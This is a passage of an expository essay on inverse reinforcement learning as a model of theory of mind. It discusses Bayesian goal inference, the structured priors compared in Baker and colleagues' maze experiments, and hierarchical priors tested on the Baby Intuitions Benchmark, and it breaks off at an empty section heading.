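# Structured priors, dynamic Bayesian networks and compositional desires in inverse reinforcement learning for theory of mind

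## How inverse reinforcement learning infers mental states

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict someone's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to them. People use it all day, mostly without noticing. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is walking down a street when she pauses, turns and runs back the other way. An onlooker sees only her movement and has to infer the reason for it. She might have changed her mind about where she was going, or she might have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next one. Or perhaps she is simply erratic.

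Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's reward function from its actions. A reward function assigns each state of the world a number for how much the agent gains there. Stuart Russell named the problem in 1998, drawing on econometrics. Psychologists use much the same mathematics to describe how an observer infers an agent's mental states from its actions. Julian Jara-Ettinger outlined the case for treating the two inferences as one problem in *Theory of Mind as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (2023), Ruiz-Serra and Harré reviewed the existing algorithms to see which parts of theory of mind they could supply.

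In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe a forward model, which takes beliefs, goals and desires as input and predicts choices. An inverse model uses the forward model, as one of its components, to infer beliefs, goals and desires from choices. *Learning from other minds*, a critique of leaner accounts of social learning, gives a reason to think that people have such a forward model. People draw flexible conclusions from a single observation of someone else, which they could not do with only a record of which actions led to which outcomes.

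### A model of the agent

The usual forward model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a probability of starting in each state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it may not. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

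Utility is the reward an agent obtains minus the cost of its actions, and in simple settings the costs largely determine what the agent does. Baker and colleagues ran their experiments with animated mazes, in which the state consists of the positions of the agent, the walls and the possible goals. A step north, south, east or west costs 1 and a diagonal step costs $\sqrt{2}$. Standing still also costs 1, so the agent has a reason to keep moving. The costs stop when the agent reaches its goal. A rational agent therefore takes the shortest path, even though the model contains no explicit rule to do so.

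Planning means looking past the next step. The long-run utility of an action is what it yields at once plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward minus the cost of the action, and $V(s')$ is the agent's expected utility from state $s'$ onwards if it follows its policy.

An agent that always took the action with the highest $Q$ would be a bad model of anybody. One detour would have probability zero under every desire that made it a detour, and the observer would have to throw all those desires out. The softmax choice rule leaves room for error:

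$$P(a \mid s,d) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_d(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\,Q_d(s,a')\big)}$$

The subscript $d$ marks the desire that supplies the rewards. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows its chance of making a mistake approaches zero. Ruiz-Serra and Harré note that the exponential form has the greatest entropy of all policies with a given average $Q$, so it assumes the least beyond that average.

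In many situations, people are not even approximately rational in this sense. Ho and Griffiths point out that from the 1970s onwards Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others documented systematic violations of the axioms behind expected utility. Baker and colleagues accept this and give two answers. People may plan nearly optimally when finding their way through space. And the observer's model of other people may be simpler than people are, just as intuitive physics is simpler than physics. I think the second answer is stronger for theory of mind, because there the forward model has to match what observers expect of agents.

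 The price is that an inference can agree with human judgement and still be wrong about the agent.

### From actions back to desires

The observer wants the probability of a desire given the actions, and the forward model supplies the probability of the actions given the desire. Bayes' rule connects them. The joint probability of a desire $d$ and a sequence of actions $A$ in an environment $E$ factors in two ways, $P(d \mid A,E)\,P(A \mid E)$ and $P(A \mid d,E)\,P(d \mid E)$. Set these equal and divide by $P(A \mid E)$, which is the same for every desire, and what remains is

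$$P(d \mid A,E) \propto P(A \mid d,E)\,P(d \mid E)$$

The likelihood $P(A \mid d,E)$ is the product of the softmax probabilities of the individual actions, since the policy depends only on the current state. The prior $P(d \mid E)$ is the probability the observer assigns to $d$ before seeing any actions.

Suppose the woman stands on a straight pavement with a mailbox five squares to the east and a café five squares to the west, and each step costs 1. If she wants the mailbox, stepping east commits her to a total cost of 5. Stepping west first commits her to 7, because she has to come back. The two actions differ in utility by 2. With $\beta = 1$ the softmax rule gives the better one a probability of

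$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5}+e^{-7}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

If she wants the café, the preference reverses and a step east has probability 0.12. An observer who starts with even odds and sees one step east assigns probability $\frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88$ to her wanting the mailbox. A second step east raises this to 0.98.

A strong prior can outweigh early evidence. An observer who knows that she goes to the café nine days in ten gives the mailbox a prior probability of 0.1, and one step east raises it only to 0.45. If she stands still instead, the probability stays at 0.1, because a pause reduces her reward by the same amount wherever she is heading and is therefore equally likely under both desires. The update depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, so even a quite improbable action can be uninformative.

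Suppose she takes two steps east, turns, and takes three steps west. The steps east cancel two of the steps west, so the café gets a probability of 0.88, the same as after one step west. But to explain the whole path by a desire for the café, the model has to treat the first two steps as noise, each with a probability of 0.12, because it assumes she has one fixed desire. This is the "erratic" reading of the woman in the street, which most onlookers would try last.

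The environment appears in every term, and people seem to rely on it from infancy. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others in which infants aged six to twelve months watched simple shapes move. The infants could infer the likely value of the environment, the action or the goal when given the other two.

### One best reward function, or several with weights

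Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its first algorithmic treatment, and their method returns a single reward function. It starts from a policy that it takes to be optimal and asks which rewards would make it so. Write $a_1$ for the action that the policy takes in each state, $T_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state. The condition, for every other action $a$, is

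$$(T_{a_1} - T_a)(I - \gamma T_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

The product $(I - \gamma T_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the long-run value of each state under the policy. So the inequality requires that, from every state, the chosen action lead to states with an average value at least as high as under any other action. Many reward functions satisfy this condition. Ng and Russell choose the one that maximizes the value lost by departing from the policy for a single step, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards.

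Bayesian inverse planning, the form of IRL that cognitive scientists use most, returns a probability for each candidate. It also tends to consider a narrower range of candidates: in the early models the only question is which state is the goal. The difference from a single best answer shows up in prediction. To predict the next action, Baker and colleagues average over desires, weighting each by its posterior probability:

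$$P(A' \mid A,E) = \sum_d P(A' \mid d,E)\,P(d \mid A,E)$$

After one step east from even odds, this puts the probability of another step east at $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or 0.79. An observer who considered only the most probable goal, the mailbox, would predict 0.88, which is too high because it ignores the 0.12 probability that she wants the café.

The two approaches overlap. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian IRL infers a distribution over unrestricted reward functions. They argued that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of Bayesian IRL that finds the peak of the posterior under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. Some methods use both approaches. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* first estimates a posterior over a set of baseline reward profiles for each member of a team, then applies a standard IRL method to infer each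 member's reward function.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

The inverse problem is ill-posed because more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so this reward function satisfies Ng and Russell's inequality whatever the agent does. The softmax rule effectively rules it out, because an indifferent agent would choose actions at random and would be very unlikely to move steadily towards the mailbox, as the woman does.

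Other ambiguities remain. Doubling every reward and cost while halving $\beta$ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a strong desire pursued carelessly from a weak one pursued carefully. Planning errors create a harder version of this problem. Similarly, if the woman gains one unit of reward for stepping on to a particular paving stone and loses one unit for stepping off it, then without discounting, every route to the mailbox keeps the same total reward. Her behaviour does not change, so the observer cannot rule out that she likes the stone.

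Ruiz-Serra and Harré report a result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that a single reward function is not identifiable even when the observer knows the optimal policy completely, so more data of the same kind does not help. Cao and colleagues also found that the reward can become identifiable up to a constant if the observer sees the agent's policy under different transition probabilities or different discount factors. For example, somebody who goes to the same café every morning may like the coffee or the barista, and an observer could find out which by seeing whether the visits continue after the barista leaves.

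Different reward functions can explain the same behavior, and this ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Two reward functions can predict the same choices in one environment and different choices in another, and attributing a desire to an agent is useful largely because it helps predict what the agent will do in new situations. Ruiz-Serra and Harré hold that learning an agent's exact reward function is usually impossible and also unnecessary, because the observer needs it only to act well in a particular interaction. That is fair as long as the interaction stays the same. To predict behavior after it changes, the observer needs some way to prefer one reward function over the others, and in a Bayesian model that preference has to come from the prior.

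### What a list of rewards leaves out

Ramachandran and Amir's priors for the basic form of inverse reinforcement learning treat the reward in each state as an independent draw from the same distribution, whether uniform, Gaussian, Laplacian or beta, so learning that the woman likes one café gives the observer no information about whether she would like another. Human observers plainly expect a person's desires to be related. Baker and colleagues sketch a fuller model in which general preferences across situations give rise to the particular goal an agent has today, but the models they tested leave out those general preferences. Jara-Ettinger's proposal also has to account for familiarity with individuals. Ruiz-Serra and Harré cite him for the idea that an observer may build a model of one particular agent and refine it over repeated meetings.

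A reward function also does not make explicit how desires combine. Suppose that the woman wants to post her letter and then have coffee. Rewards for reaching the mailbox and the café do not express this order, nor do they distinguish wanting both from being content with either. The modeller can encode these distinctions by adding states, for example to record whether she has posted the letter, but then the modeller has done the interesting part, working out how the desires combine, by hand.

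An MDP also handles beliefs poorly, because it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the current state are always accurate. This rules out the false beliefs that psychologists use to test for theory of mind. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) infers beliefs along with desires and percepts. A model of this kind represents a belief as a probability for every possible state of the world, which allows for false beliefs but attributes too much to the agent. Someone who remarks that a woman thinks the café is open has attributed one belief to her, and probably has no view about the probabilities she assigns to everything else.

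It is also somewhat unclear which mental state a reward function is supposed to represent. Ruiz-Serra and Harré equate rewards with desires and locate intentions in the policy, where the agent commits to acting. Yet one branch of the work they review, "multiple intention" IRL, sorts behaviour into clusters and fits a separate reward function to each, so there a reward function represents an intention. In the maze models it represents a goal, a single state the agent is trying to reach. A desire is what would satisfy the agent, a goal is one outcome it pursues, and an intention is the ordered sequence of goals it has chosen to satisfy the desire. The woman may desire to have the letter posted and a coffee in hand, intend to go to the mailbox and then the café, and have the mailbox as her current goal. An algorithm that recovers a high reward at the mailbox has found her goal but may have missed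 her desire and intention.

Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe IRL as compressing an agent's mental dispositions into a single reward function and a model of the environment, and they name structured priors, dynamic Bayesian networks and compositional desires among the ways researchers have restored structure. A structured prior replaces the flat $P(d \mid E)$ with one that encodes how desires arise and which of them go together. A dynamic Bayesian network, a probabilistic graph repeated at each time step, replaces the single fixed $d$ with a sequence $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and adds a rule $P(d_t \mid d_{t-1})$ for how desires change from one step to the next. Compositional desires are built from simpler ones with operators such as "and", "or" and "then", which changes what $d$ can be and therefore the rewards that enter the likelihood.

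These categories overlap. A grammar that generates desires also assigns them probabilities, typically lower for longer expressions, so it is a prior. A prior under which the woman has a small chance of changing her goal after each step is already a transition rule, so drawing it as a dynamic Bayesian network adds no new assumption.

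## Priors over fixed goals, changing goals and subgoals

A structured prior is a probability distribution over mental states that encodes how those states arise and how they relate to one another. The modeller usually writes it as a generative process, a series of random draws that ends with a complete mental state. The probability of a mental state is the total probability of all the ways the process can produce it. A flat prior only lists the options and their probabilities, which need not be equal. An observer who gives the café a probability of 0.9 and the mailbox 0.1 still has a flat prior, because the list doesn't include how those probabilities arise or how the two options are related.

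Structure in the prior matters once goals can change from step to step. Two possible goals over five steps make 32 sequences. Without structure, an observer must either choose 31 separate probabilities or give every sequence the same probability, which makes a woman who changes her destination at every step as likely as one who heads for the mailbox throughout. A model in which goals tend to persist needs only one number, the chance of a change at each step, to set the probability of all 32 sequences.

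Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards serves only to pick one reward function, although Ramachandran and Amir argued that one can rewrite it as a prior. It scores the reward in each state separately, so it doesn't relate desires to one another. Unlike the penalty, a structured prior is a hypothesis about agents, and an experiment can show it to be wrong.

### Three stories and a heuristic

Baker and colleagues compared three priors over goals. All three use the same forward model, including the softmax rule and its parameter $\beta$, and differ only in what a goal can be.

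Under the fixed-goal prior, the agent draws one goal at random from those available and pursues it until it is reached. This prior is flat over goals, but it has structure because it gives zero probability to any sequence in which the goal changes. An observer with this prior therefore has to treat detours as noise. Frequent detours imply a low $\beta$, which makes the direct steps weaker evidence of the goal too.

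The changing-goal prior adds a parameter $\gamma$. After each action the agent keeps its goal with probability $1-\gamma$, and otherwise draws again:

$$P(g_t = i \mid g_{t-1} = j) = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_{ij} + \gamma\,\theta_i$$

$\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same goal and 0 if they differ, and $\theta_i$ is the probability of drawing goal $i$, usually the same for every goal. The new draw can pick the old goal again, so the probability of changing goals is smaller than $\gamma$. With two equally likely goals and $\gamma = 0.25$, it is 0.125. The probability that a woman heads for the mailbox on all five steps is then 0.29. The probability that she heads for the mailbox twice and then for the café three times is 0.04, and the probability that she starts for the mailbox and switches after every step is about 0.0001.

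The subgoal prior has a parameter $\kappa$ instead. With probability $\kappa$ the agent adds a subgoal, which may be any square in the environment, then with probability $\kappa$ another, and so on until a draw fails. Then it draws a final goal. The probability of exactly $n$ subgoals is

$$P(n) = (1-\kappa)\,\kappa^n$$

though Baker and colleagues allowed at most one in their experiments. The agent plans a route to the first item on its list, and on reaching it plans a route to the next. Baker and colleagues call the list a complex goal, but it is an intention in the sense defined earlier. A list of this kind cannot express wanting either of two things, and Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues later gave desires the logical structure to do so.

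Setting $\gamma$ or $\kappa$ to zero gives back the fixed-goal prior. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives something quite different. The term with $\delta_{ij}$ disappears, the agent draws a fresh goal after every action, and earlier steps no longer carry any information about the current goal:

$$P(g_t \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t, g_t)\,\theta_{g_t}$$

Baker and colleagues use this limiting case as their version of a motion-cue heuristic, inspired by earlier proposals that people judge movement from simple local cues. An observer using the heuristic assumes that the agent's goal is probably whatever the agent last moved towards. It is a useful comparison because it takes almost no computation and gives much the same answer as the full models when an agent walks straight to one place.

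### Four readings of one detour

In the earlier example, the woman on the pavement takes two steps east towards the mailbox, turns, and takes three steps west towards the café. With $\beta$ still at 1, each step goes towards her current goal with probability 0.88. Here $\gamma$ is 0.25, and the subgoal prior gives an even chance that she has one subgoal, which is equally likely to be on any of the ten squares other than her starting point.

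The fixed-goal observer assigns the café a probability of 0.88, as before. Because it assumes a single goal for the whole path, this means she was probably heading to the café even while she was walking away from it.

With the changing-goal prior, the observer gives the mailbox a probability of 0.96 after the two steps east, and the café 0.97 by the end of the path. The observer updates these probabilities after every step, as in a dynamic Bayesian network. At the end, it still gives a probability of 0.82 that she was heading for the mailbox on the second step, so it infers that she changed her mind.

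For an observer with the subgoal prior, the most likely explanation, with probability 0.65, is that she wanted to visit the square where she turned and then go to the café. A subgoal on that particular square followed by the café is ten times less likely beforehand than the café alone, but it explains her two steps away from the café as steps toward the subgoal. Each of those steps favors the subgoal explanation by a factor of $0.88/0.12$, or about 7.4. Together they favor it by a factor of about 55, which outweighs the factor of 10 against it. If she had strayed by only one step, the factor of 7.4 would have been too small, and the café alone would have remained the more likely explanation. Baker and colleagues describe this trade-off as a Bayesian version of Occam's razor.

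The heuristic observer sees a step west and gives the café 0.88. The turn plays no part in the judgement.

The priors also lead to different predictions, especially for another day. Suppose that tomorrow she starts two squares further west, with the same intention if she has one. The fixed-goal observer expects her to go straight to the café. The observer who inferred an errand expects her to walk east first, past today's starting point, to the square where she turned. The observer who thinks she changes her mind expects her first goal tomorrow to be drawn anew.

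| Prior | Café is the (final) goal now | Mailbox was the (final) goal at step 2, in hindsight | Next step is west | First step tomorrow is east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Subgoals | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All four observers agree that she is now going to the café. To find out which prior people use, an experimenter has to ask about the past or about a new starting point, or choose paths on which the observers would disagree about her current goal.

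### Three experiments in a maze

Baker and colleagues did all of these things. Their participants, drawn from MIT's subject pool, watched a small circle move through a maze. A cover story presented the circle as a member of an intelligent alien species.

In the first experiment, 16 people judged the alien's goal while it was still on its way. The maze was 17 squares by 9, with three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway along the path, and participants picked the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw each path up to its last stopping point, with a red cross on an earlier spot, and rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that spot. There were 95 of these animations.

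In the third experiment, 23 people predicted the alien's route through a maze with one visible goal. They watched the alien reach the goal, then saw two routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through a possible subgoal, and rated which one the alien was more likely to take. They did this four times in each of eight conditions, seeing one more example path each time.

Baker and colleagues scored each prior by repeatedly fitting its parameters to a random sample of the judgements and correlating its predictions with the remaining judgements. This guards against favouring a prior merely because it has an extra parameter.

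| | During the path | In hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal prior performed best in the first experiment. Its lead over the heuristic was small but statistically significant (p = 0.032), and all four models made similar predictions on most trials. The predictions differed mainly for mazes with a gap in the wall, where the alien sometimes walked around the wall instead of through the gap. An alien heading for goal B, in the lower right corner, would have used the gap, so going around suggested goal A, in the upper right. On the tenth step, the alien's latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, which shows that they remembered the detour. The heuristic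 does not take the detour into account, so it rated the two goals nearly equal.

On the next step some of the aliens turned clearly towards B, and participants switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability, because one step could not outweigh all the earlier evidence, and the subgoal model shifted only weakly towards B. So participants had used the whole path but were also willing to abandon the conclusion they had drawn from it. A moderate $\gamma$ allows both, and the best-fitting value was 0.25. However, the correlations use ratings averaged over all 16 participants, so we cannot tell from them whether each person reasoned this way or whether different people used different strategies.

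The hindsight experiment distinguished the models more clearly. The fixed-goal and subgoal models each predicted the same answer for every point on a path, because both assume one final goal throughout. Participants' answers varied along the path, and the changing-goal model's predictions matched them closely.

This is a clear failure for the fixed-goal prior, but for the subgoal prior it may be partly due to the scoring. Baker and colleagues asked people what the alien had in mind at the marked point, then compared their ratings with the model's probabilities for the final goal. Someone who plans to post a letter and then go to a café has the mailbox in mind while walking to it. If the comparison had used the subgoal model's probabilities for the item the agent was currently pursuing, those would have varied along the path, but we can't tell from the published correlations how well they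 would have matched people's ratings.

The ranking of the models reversed in the third experiment. Baker and colleagues designed it around the concern that an observer can explain any deviation in any path by adding enough subgoals. In their example, a small deviation on someone's walk home from work one evening is little evidence of a subgoal. If the same person goes a few blocks out of the way at the same spot every day, there is probably a shop there. The evidence is stronger still if the person also passes through that spot when coming from a doctor's office across town.

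Participants' predictions followed this pattern. They came to expect the indirect route when the example paths bent well away from the shortest one, and they grew more confident as more paths from other starting points bent at the same place. They expected the direct route when a wall explained the bend or when the paths shared no midpoint. The subgoal model reproduced both the final judgements and how quickly they built up. It did so for nearly any value of $\kappa$ up to 0.95, as long as $\beta$ was at least 2. The fit depended mainly on whether the prior allowed subgoals, and much less on how much probability it assigned to them.

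The fixed-goal model predicted the direct route on every trial, regardless of the examples. To let the changing-goal model predict new routes, Baker and colleagues extended it to learn from the examples how often the alien chose each of two goals. It could then learn that the alien headed for the midpoint about half the time and for the end the other half. But it could not represent that the midpoint came first, and it predicted further arbitrary changes.

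### A different prior for each task

One prior fit the data best in two of these experiments, and another did in the third. A sceptic could object that the modellers changed their assumptions to suit the data. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis argue that Bayesian psychology in general has this problem, because modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that the models become unfalsifiable. They also argue that the models rarely predict data better than simpler alternatives. Marcus and Davis (2013) similarly object to post hoc practices in the field in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*

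The charge of unfalsifiability fails against each prior taken alone, because a prior can fit the data poorly across a wide range of parameter values. Baker and colleagues tried such a range, and the fixed-goal model's correlation never exceeded 0.83 in the first experiment or 0.58 in the second. The subgoal model's correlation never exceeded 0.59 in the second.

The criticism applies more strongly to the choice among priors and to the parameters, which also changed. The best $\gamma$ for the changing-goal model rose from 0.25 for judgments made during the path to 0.65 for those made in hindsight, while its best $\beta$ fell from 2 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have caused some of this, because participants in the hindsight experiment were told that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. The task may also have been harder, and being asked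 about earlier goals may have suggested to participants that goals change. These explanations are plausible, but none of the three experiments varied the instructions to check.

On the choice of prior, their reply is that observers make the same choice themselves. People can represent goals in several ways, and in each setting they adopt the representation that best explains the behaviour they see. Baker and colleagues formalise this as a hierarchical model with two levels. At the upper level the observer infers which kind of prior applies, and at the lower level which goal the agent has. The score for a prior $M$ is its marginal likelihood, the probability it gives to all the paths in an experiment after averaging over goals and parameter values:

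$$P(\text{paths} \mid M) = \prod_i \sum_{g} P(\text{path}_i \mid g, M)\,P(g \mid M)$$

with a further average over $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$, which the formula omits. Participants' judgements do not enter into it, and that makes it a real constraint. The modeller can no longer pick whichever prior fits the judgements best, because the paths have already picked one.

In each experiment, the prior with the highest score also best matched people's judgements. In the first, the changing-goal prior had a log score of −641.9 against −651.6 for subgoals, which corresponds to odds of about 16,000 to one. It also scored higher in the second, at −832.4 against −860.1. In the third, the subgoal prior scored higher, at −236.5 against −294.3.

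This partly answers the objection. Three successes out of three are encouraging, but the sample is small, and the agreement breaks down below first place. In the first experiment the motion heuristic had the lowest score, slightly below even the fixed-goal prior, yet it matched people's judgements second best. In the second it scored far below the subgoal prior but matched people far better. Baker and colleagues need only the top-scoring model to be right, since an observer facing odds of 16,000 to one would ignore the others. Still, a score that ranks the second-best match last is weak evidence that people are computing something like it.

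The score also uses every path in the experiment, even though participants began giving judgements after the first one. If participants infer which kind of goal applies, their answers should mix several priors early on and settle on one later. The published comparison cannot detect this shift because it fits a single prior to the whole session.

The complaint about simpler alternatives is harder to assess because the heuristic in these experiments is not very simple. It is a limiting case of the changing-goal model and still uses planned routes, so a step around a wall counts as a step towards whatever lies behind it. A rule based only on the direction of movement would probably do worse. The narrow margins in the first two experiments therefore measure what an observer gains by remembering the path. They provide little evidence about the larger claim that people need a model of planning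 at all.

A better test would include both errands and changes of mind in the same set of paths and ask participants to tell them apart. None of the three experiments did this, and none of the models allowed for both, although a single model could easily include both $\gamma$ and $\kappa$, with values that the observer learns from earlier episodes. Without such a prior, an observer who sees the woman turn around on the pavement has to decide in advance whether she is someone who runs errands or changes her mind.

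## Priors learned across occasions, people and relationships

An observer who has watched the woman on earlier days can use her past behaviour as evidence about whether she runs errands or changes her mind, instead of deciding in advance. This requires a hierarchical prior, in which a person's lasting preferences generate her goal on each occasion and a population distribution generates each person's preferences. Goals on different days are then related, and so are the preferences of different people.

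Jara-Ettinger argues that many combinations of costs and rewards can explain the same actions, so an observer also has to know what people generally want, what usually matters in that kind of situation, and what the particular person is like.

### Three coffees and a path towards tea

Suppose that the woman gets either coffee or tea each morning, and that $\theta$ is her probability of choosing coffee. The prior draws $\theta$ once, for her, and then draws every morning's goal from it:

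$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(a,b), \qquad P(g_i = \text{coffee} \mid \theta) = \theta$$

The Beta distribution is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, and $a$ and $b$ work like counts of coffees and teas seen beforehand. If she then chooses coffee on $c$ of $n$ mornings, the probability of coffee on the next is

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+n}$$

Beta(1,1) makes every value of $\theta$ equally likely. After three coffees in three mornings, the probability of coffee next time is $4/5$, or 0.8. On the fourth morning the observer sees part of her path, and that part is twice as likely if she is going for tea. The odds on coffee fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so its probability falls to 0.67. An observer who sees the same steps without knowing the history starts at 1:1 and ends at 0.33, and so concludes that she is probably going for tea.

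A single observed step can still outweigh the history. In the earlier example, with $\beta = 1$, one whole step towards a goal was 7.4 times as likely as a step away from it. Such a step towards the tea shop would lower even the experienced observer's probability for the other goal to 0.35.

If the observer loses sight of her before she arrives, the fourth morning counts as a coffee with probability 0.67 and as a tea with probability 0.33. Averaging over the two gives a probability of 0.78 for coffee on the fifth, slightly less than the earlier 0.80. An observer who recorded the likelier goal as a fact would instead raise the probability to 0.83, even though the only new evidence favoured tea.

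An observer can estimate $a$ and $b$ from other people's choices. In a town where nearly everyone has a fixed habit, half of them coffee and half tea, a suitable prior for a stranger is Beta(0.1, 0.1). This gives coffee a probability of 0.5 at first, and seeing the stranger choose it once raises that to 0.92. If everyone instead switches freely between the two, Beta(10, 10) is closer, and one coffee raises the probability from 0.5 to only 0.52. The observer can therefore learn from other people's behaviour how much a single choice reveals about somebody new, even when that behaviour doesn't help predict her first choice. It can also mislead the observer if she belongs to a different population from the one the observer has in mind.

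### Learning an agent's habits from eight videos

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues, 2021) is a set of tests that require a model to carry information from one episode to the next. Each test shows eight videos of simple shapes moving around a grid, in which an agent behaves consistently, and then two endings, which the designers label expected and unexpected. A model succeeds if it rates the unexpected ending as more surprising. In one task, the agent goes to the same object eight times, the two objects swap places, and the agent then goes either to the same object or to the same location. Another task replaces the agent with a new one, which need not share the first one's preference. Others involve blocked goals, needless detours and a key that the agent no longer needs.

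Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, applied a hierarchical prior to these tasks. In their model, an agent has the same preferences among objects, and the same efficiency, in every episode in which it appears. The prior on preferences is a flat Dirichlet distribution, which extends the uniform Beta to more than two options. With two objects, eight trips to the same one give a probability of $9/10$ for a ninth. A new agent has no history, so its probability of choosing each object is 0.5 and neither choice is surprising. An agent that has taken eight pointless detours gets a low estimate of efficiency, so another detour is less surprising than it would be from an agent that had taken short paths.

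The model scored close to perfect on most of the tasks, ahead of the deep-learning and imitation-learning systems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with. Because its prior on preferences is flat, the model learns about an individual but carries nothing over from one individual to another, although such transfer would do little to raise its score on this benchmark.

A near-perfect score measures agreement with the designers' labels, but it is less clear how well those labels match infants' expectations. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom and timed how long they looked at each ending. In the main experiment, with 58 infants, looking times reliably followed the labels in only two of the six tasks. The infants looked longer when an agent went to a new object (p = 0.049) and when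 a previously efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.008). In the task with the new agent, they looked slightly longer at the *expected* ending (p = 0.071). Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the new agent may have caught their attention because it appeared only in that ending, so the result doesn't show that infants expect everyone to share the same tastes.

They also tested three neural networks, none of which responded like the infants. Across the six tasks, the networks' average errors in matching infants' looking times ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, compared with 0.143 for a baseline that always predicted no surprise.

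Neural models have improved since those early baselines. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, used a video transformer that came closer to infants' responses but tended to rely on quirks of its training data. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, reported the best results yet on three of five tasks, with improvements of up to 48.9%. They say their network improved because it ties preferences to specific agents, which existing methods did not do. That is a fair criticism of earlier networks, but a hierarchical prior ties preferences to agents by construction. A 2025 paper on visual learning, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, still listed goal attribution as a weakness of neural models.

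### Assuming that other people believe what the observer believes

Beliefs need a prior as well, and the space of possibilities is much larger. In an example from Jara-Ettinger, Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits. An onlooker infers that she didn't know it contained leftover wine, but doesn't consider whether she knows the speed of sound. He proposes that observers start with their own view of the situation and infer only the differences that matter.

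He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how much work the assumption could save. Take $n$ yes-or-no facts, and let the agent disagree with the observer about each with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A particular set of beliefs with $k$ disagreements then has the prior probability

$$P(b) = \varepsilon^k (1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}$$

Twenty facts allow more than a million sets of beliefs, but only 21 of those sets contain at most one disagreement. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, those 21 hold 94% of the probability. An observer could check them first and check the rest only if none of them explained the behaviour.

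Problems arise when the observer is wrong. Jara-Ettinger opens with a similar case, in which someone waits in a coffee shop for a friend who doesn't arrive, and wonders whether she got distracted or mistook the date. The person then remembers that the shop has a second branch, next to the friend's office, and realises that she is probably there. Until then, the person couldn't consider the right explanation because they, like the friend, had forgotten that the shop had two branches.

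Suppose the observer thinks the woman's café is to the west and the tea shop to the east, not knowing that the café has moved next to the tea shop. From her history, the observer puts the probability that she wants coffee at 0.8. She then takes two steps east. If the observer allows a 0.02 chance that she disagrees about where the café is, this probability falls to 0.13, and the observer concludes that she no longer likes coffee. Even within the remaining 0.13, the observer wrongly assumes that she has made a mistake. About half is the probability that she wants coffee but is walking the wrong way by accident, and the other half is the probability that she wants coffee but has a false belief about where the café is.

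A less certain observer gives a 0.1 probability to the café having moved and assumes that a regular customer would know. After the same two steps, the probability that she wants coffee is 0.32, and the probability that the café has moved has risen to 0.34. Her behaviour is now evidence about the café's location as well as her desires, as it is in models that infer beliefs and desires jointly. The prior should therefore depend on who is in a position to know. An observer can reasonably assume that the agent shares their beliefs about a wall both can see, but not about a place that the agent visits daily and the observer never does. Assuming shared beliefs is also a mistake when the observer knows more than the agent, an error that psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

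### A prior on accuracy

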